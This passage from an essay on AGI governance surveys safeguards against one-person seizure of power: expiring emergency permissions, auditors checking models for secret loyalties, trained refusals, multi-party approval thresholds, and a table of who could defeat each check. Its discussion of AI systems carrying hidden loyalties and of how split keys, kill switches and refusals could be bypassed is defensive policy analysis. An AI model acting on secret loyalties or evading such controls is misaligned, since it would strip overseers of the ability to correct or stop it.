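Harris and Harris expect that a small group will have to make some urgent decisions in real time, and recommend defining those decisions narrowly in advance. The traditional safeguard on emergency powers is an end date. South Africa's constitution also requires more support to keep these powers than to get them. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60 percent of the members.

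The Roman triumvirs stayed in power after their term ended because they controlled the armies. An AGI project could use its computers to enforce an end date on emergency powers. It would issue a temporary permission that expired automatically, and the system would then lock until enough keyholders renewed the permission. This would work only if the person with emergency powers did not also control the computers that checked the permission.

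It is hard to guarantee that overseers get good advice. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in AI companies and government that some companies used their policy teams to filter what officials learned. They want overseers to speak directly and constantly with the researchers. They also suggest that nobody should consult an AI alone once tests show that it is highly persuasive. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate the project's risks from those who manage them, so that nobody has to evaluate their own work.

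Outside auditors could check a model for secret loyalties. Forethought argues in its report on coups that auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. The nuclear safety board's experience suggests that a legal right to this information isn't enough. A stronger rule would forbid the project to use any model the auditors had not been able to examine fully, so officials who withheld records would delay their own project.

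A single international project would make independent audits harder. The report on coups warns that one leading project would understand secret loyalties far better than anyone outside it, and that the AI systems used for an audit might have secret loyalties themselves. It advises governments not to centralize development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. The Intelsat plan is meant to give the project at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down without a competitor overtaking it. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations about that plan. The choice between one project and several depends on whether a race between projects is more dangerous than a takeover of a single project, and neither document settles that.

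### Training AI to refuse

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and reject requests to bypass a project's security or give another AI a secret loyalty. Large groups of military AI systems would act only on orders that several officials had approved, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. An AI could alert independent people if somebody asked it to help with a coup.

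Training AI to refuse orders that would help one person seize control matters most when the other measures have failed. A chief executive who had outmaneuvered the board would still need the AI to carry out orders, and it could refuse, much as Chile's police did in 1988. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so this would extend a familiar technique.

Relying on an AI to refuse to help with a coup has serious weaknesses. People may find ways to trick the AI. Many steps toward a coup also look legitimate on their own. Lobbying is legal, and people look for security flaws in order to fix them. Forethought therefore proposes keeping logs and reviewing them for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

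People will also dispute what the law requires. If two people each claim to be the lawful president, an AI that obeys the law still has to choose between them. Forethought argues that training the AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those writers too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. It recommends testing AI systems on a very large number of such cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on the systems.

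The greatest weakness is that whoever controls training can produce a version of the model that refuses nothing. Researchers sometimes need such versions to study dangerous abilities. Forethought proposes either requiring several people's permission to use them or not making them, and dividing the stages of development among different teams. Its report stresses that these controls must work against senior executives, who have the most authority to demand exceptions.

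### Deadlock and removal

A high threshold blocks good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose each of nine founders independently has an 80 percent chance of approving a sound proposal. The proposal would pass 98 percent of the time if it needed five approvals, 91 percent if it needed six, and 13 percent if it needed all nine. If a sound project needed six approvals in each of four votes, it would pass all four only about 70 percent of the time. Real governments would vote less independently, and an alliance of four could block any proposal that needed six approvals.

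Intelsat's falling threshold is a sensible way to limit deadlock over budgets and contracts. It would be dangerous for decisions about deploying AGI, because a member who wanted to act with less support could just wait for the threshold to fall. If members deadlock on those decisions, the project should probably take no action, although that would be a serious drawback if a rival outside the project were also close to building AGI.

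A more basic objection is that the leader whom these rules restrain may be able to remove them. Each measure has a different weak point:

| Route to one-person rule | Proposed measure | Who could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments | Separate appointing authorities | Someone who controls enough of those authorities |
| Dismissals | Staggered terms and protected tenure | A president whom the courts allow to fire members |
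| Vacancies | A fixed number of approvals | Whoever can amend the rule |
| Emergency powers | Permissions that expire | Whoever controls the machines that check them |
| Information | Independent advisers and auditors | Officials who withhold records |
| Control of the AI | Split keys, kill switches and trained refusals | The developer, or a government that seizes the data centers |

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but gives good reasons to adopt them anyway. A government that buys AI from a company can't change the contract without the company's agreement. Some leaders might seize power if it were easy, but not if they first had to dismantle several protections. Removing those protections would also hurt other powerful people, who might resist. Harris and Harris add that a project needs its checks in place well before anyone has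 to use them. Before AGI exists, few people know whether they will end up in control of it, so more people have reason to agree to limits.

### Laws and bills in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no American law appears to require several people to consent before a company or government agency uses AGI, and no government body appears to be responsible for collecting that consent. The Intelsat plan is still a proposal by a research organization, and Congress has not created Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

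On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a broader, bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would allow a judge in Washington to prohibit the release or use of a model, but only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A company could therefore use AGI without anyone else's consent until the government persuaded the judge to stop it. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the project could not use a new model until its board had voted to allow it.
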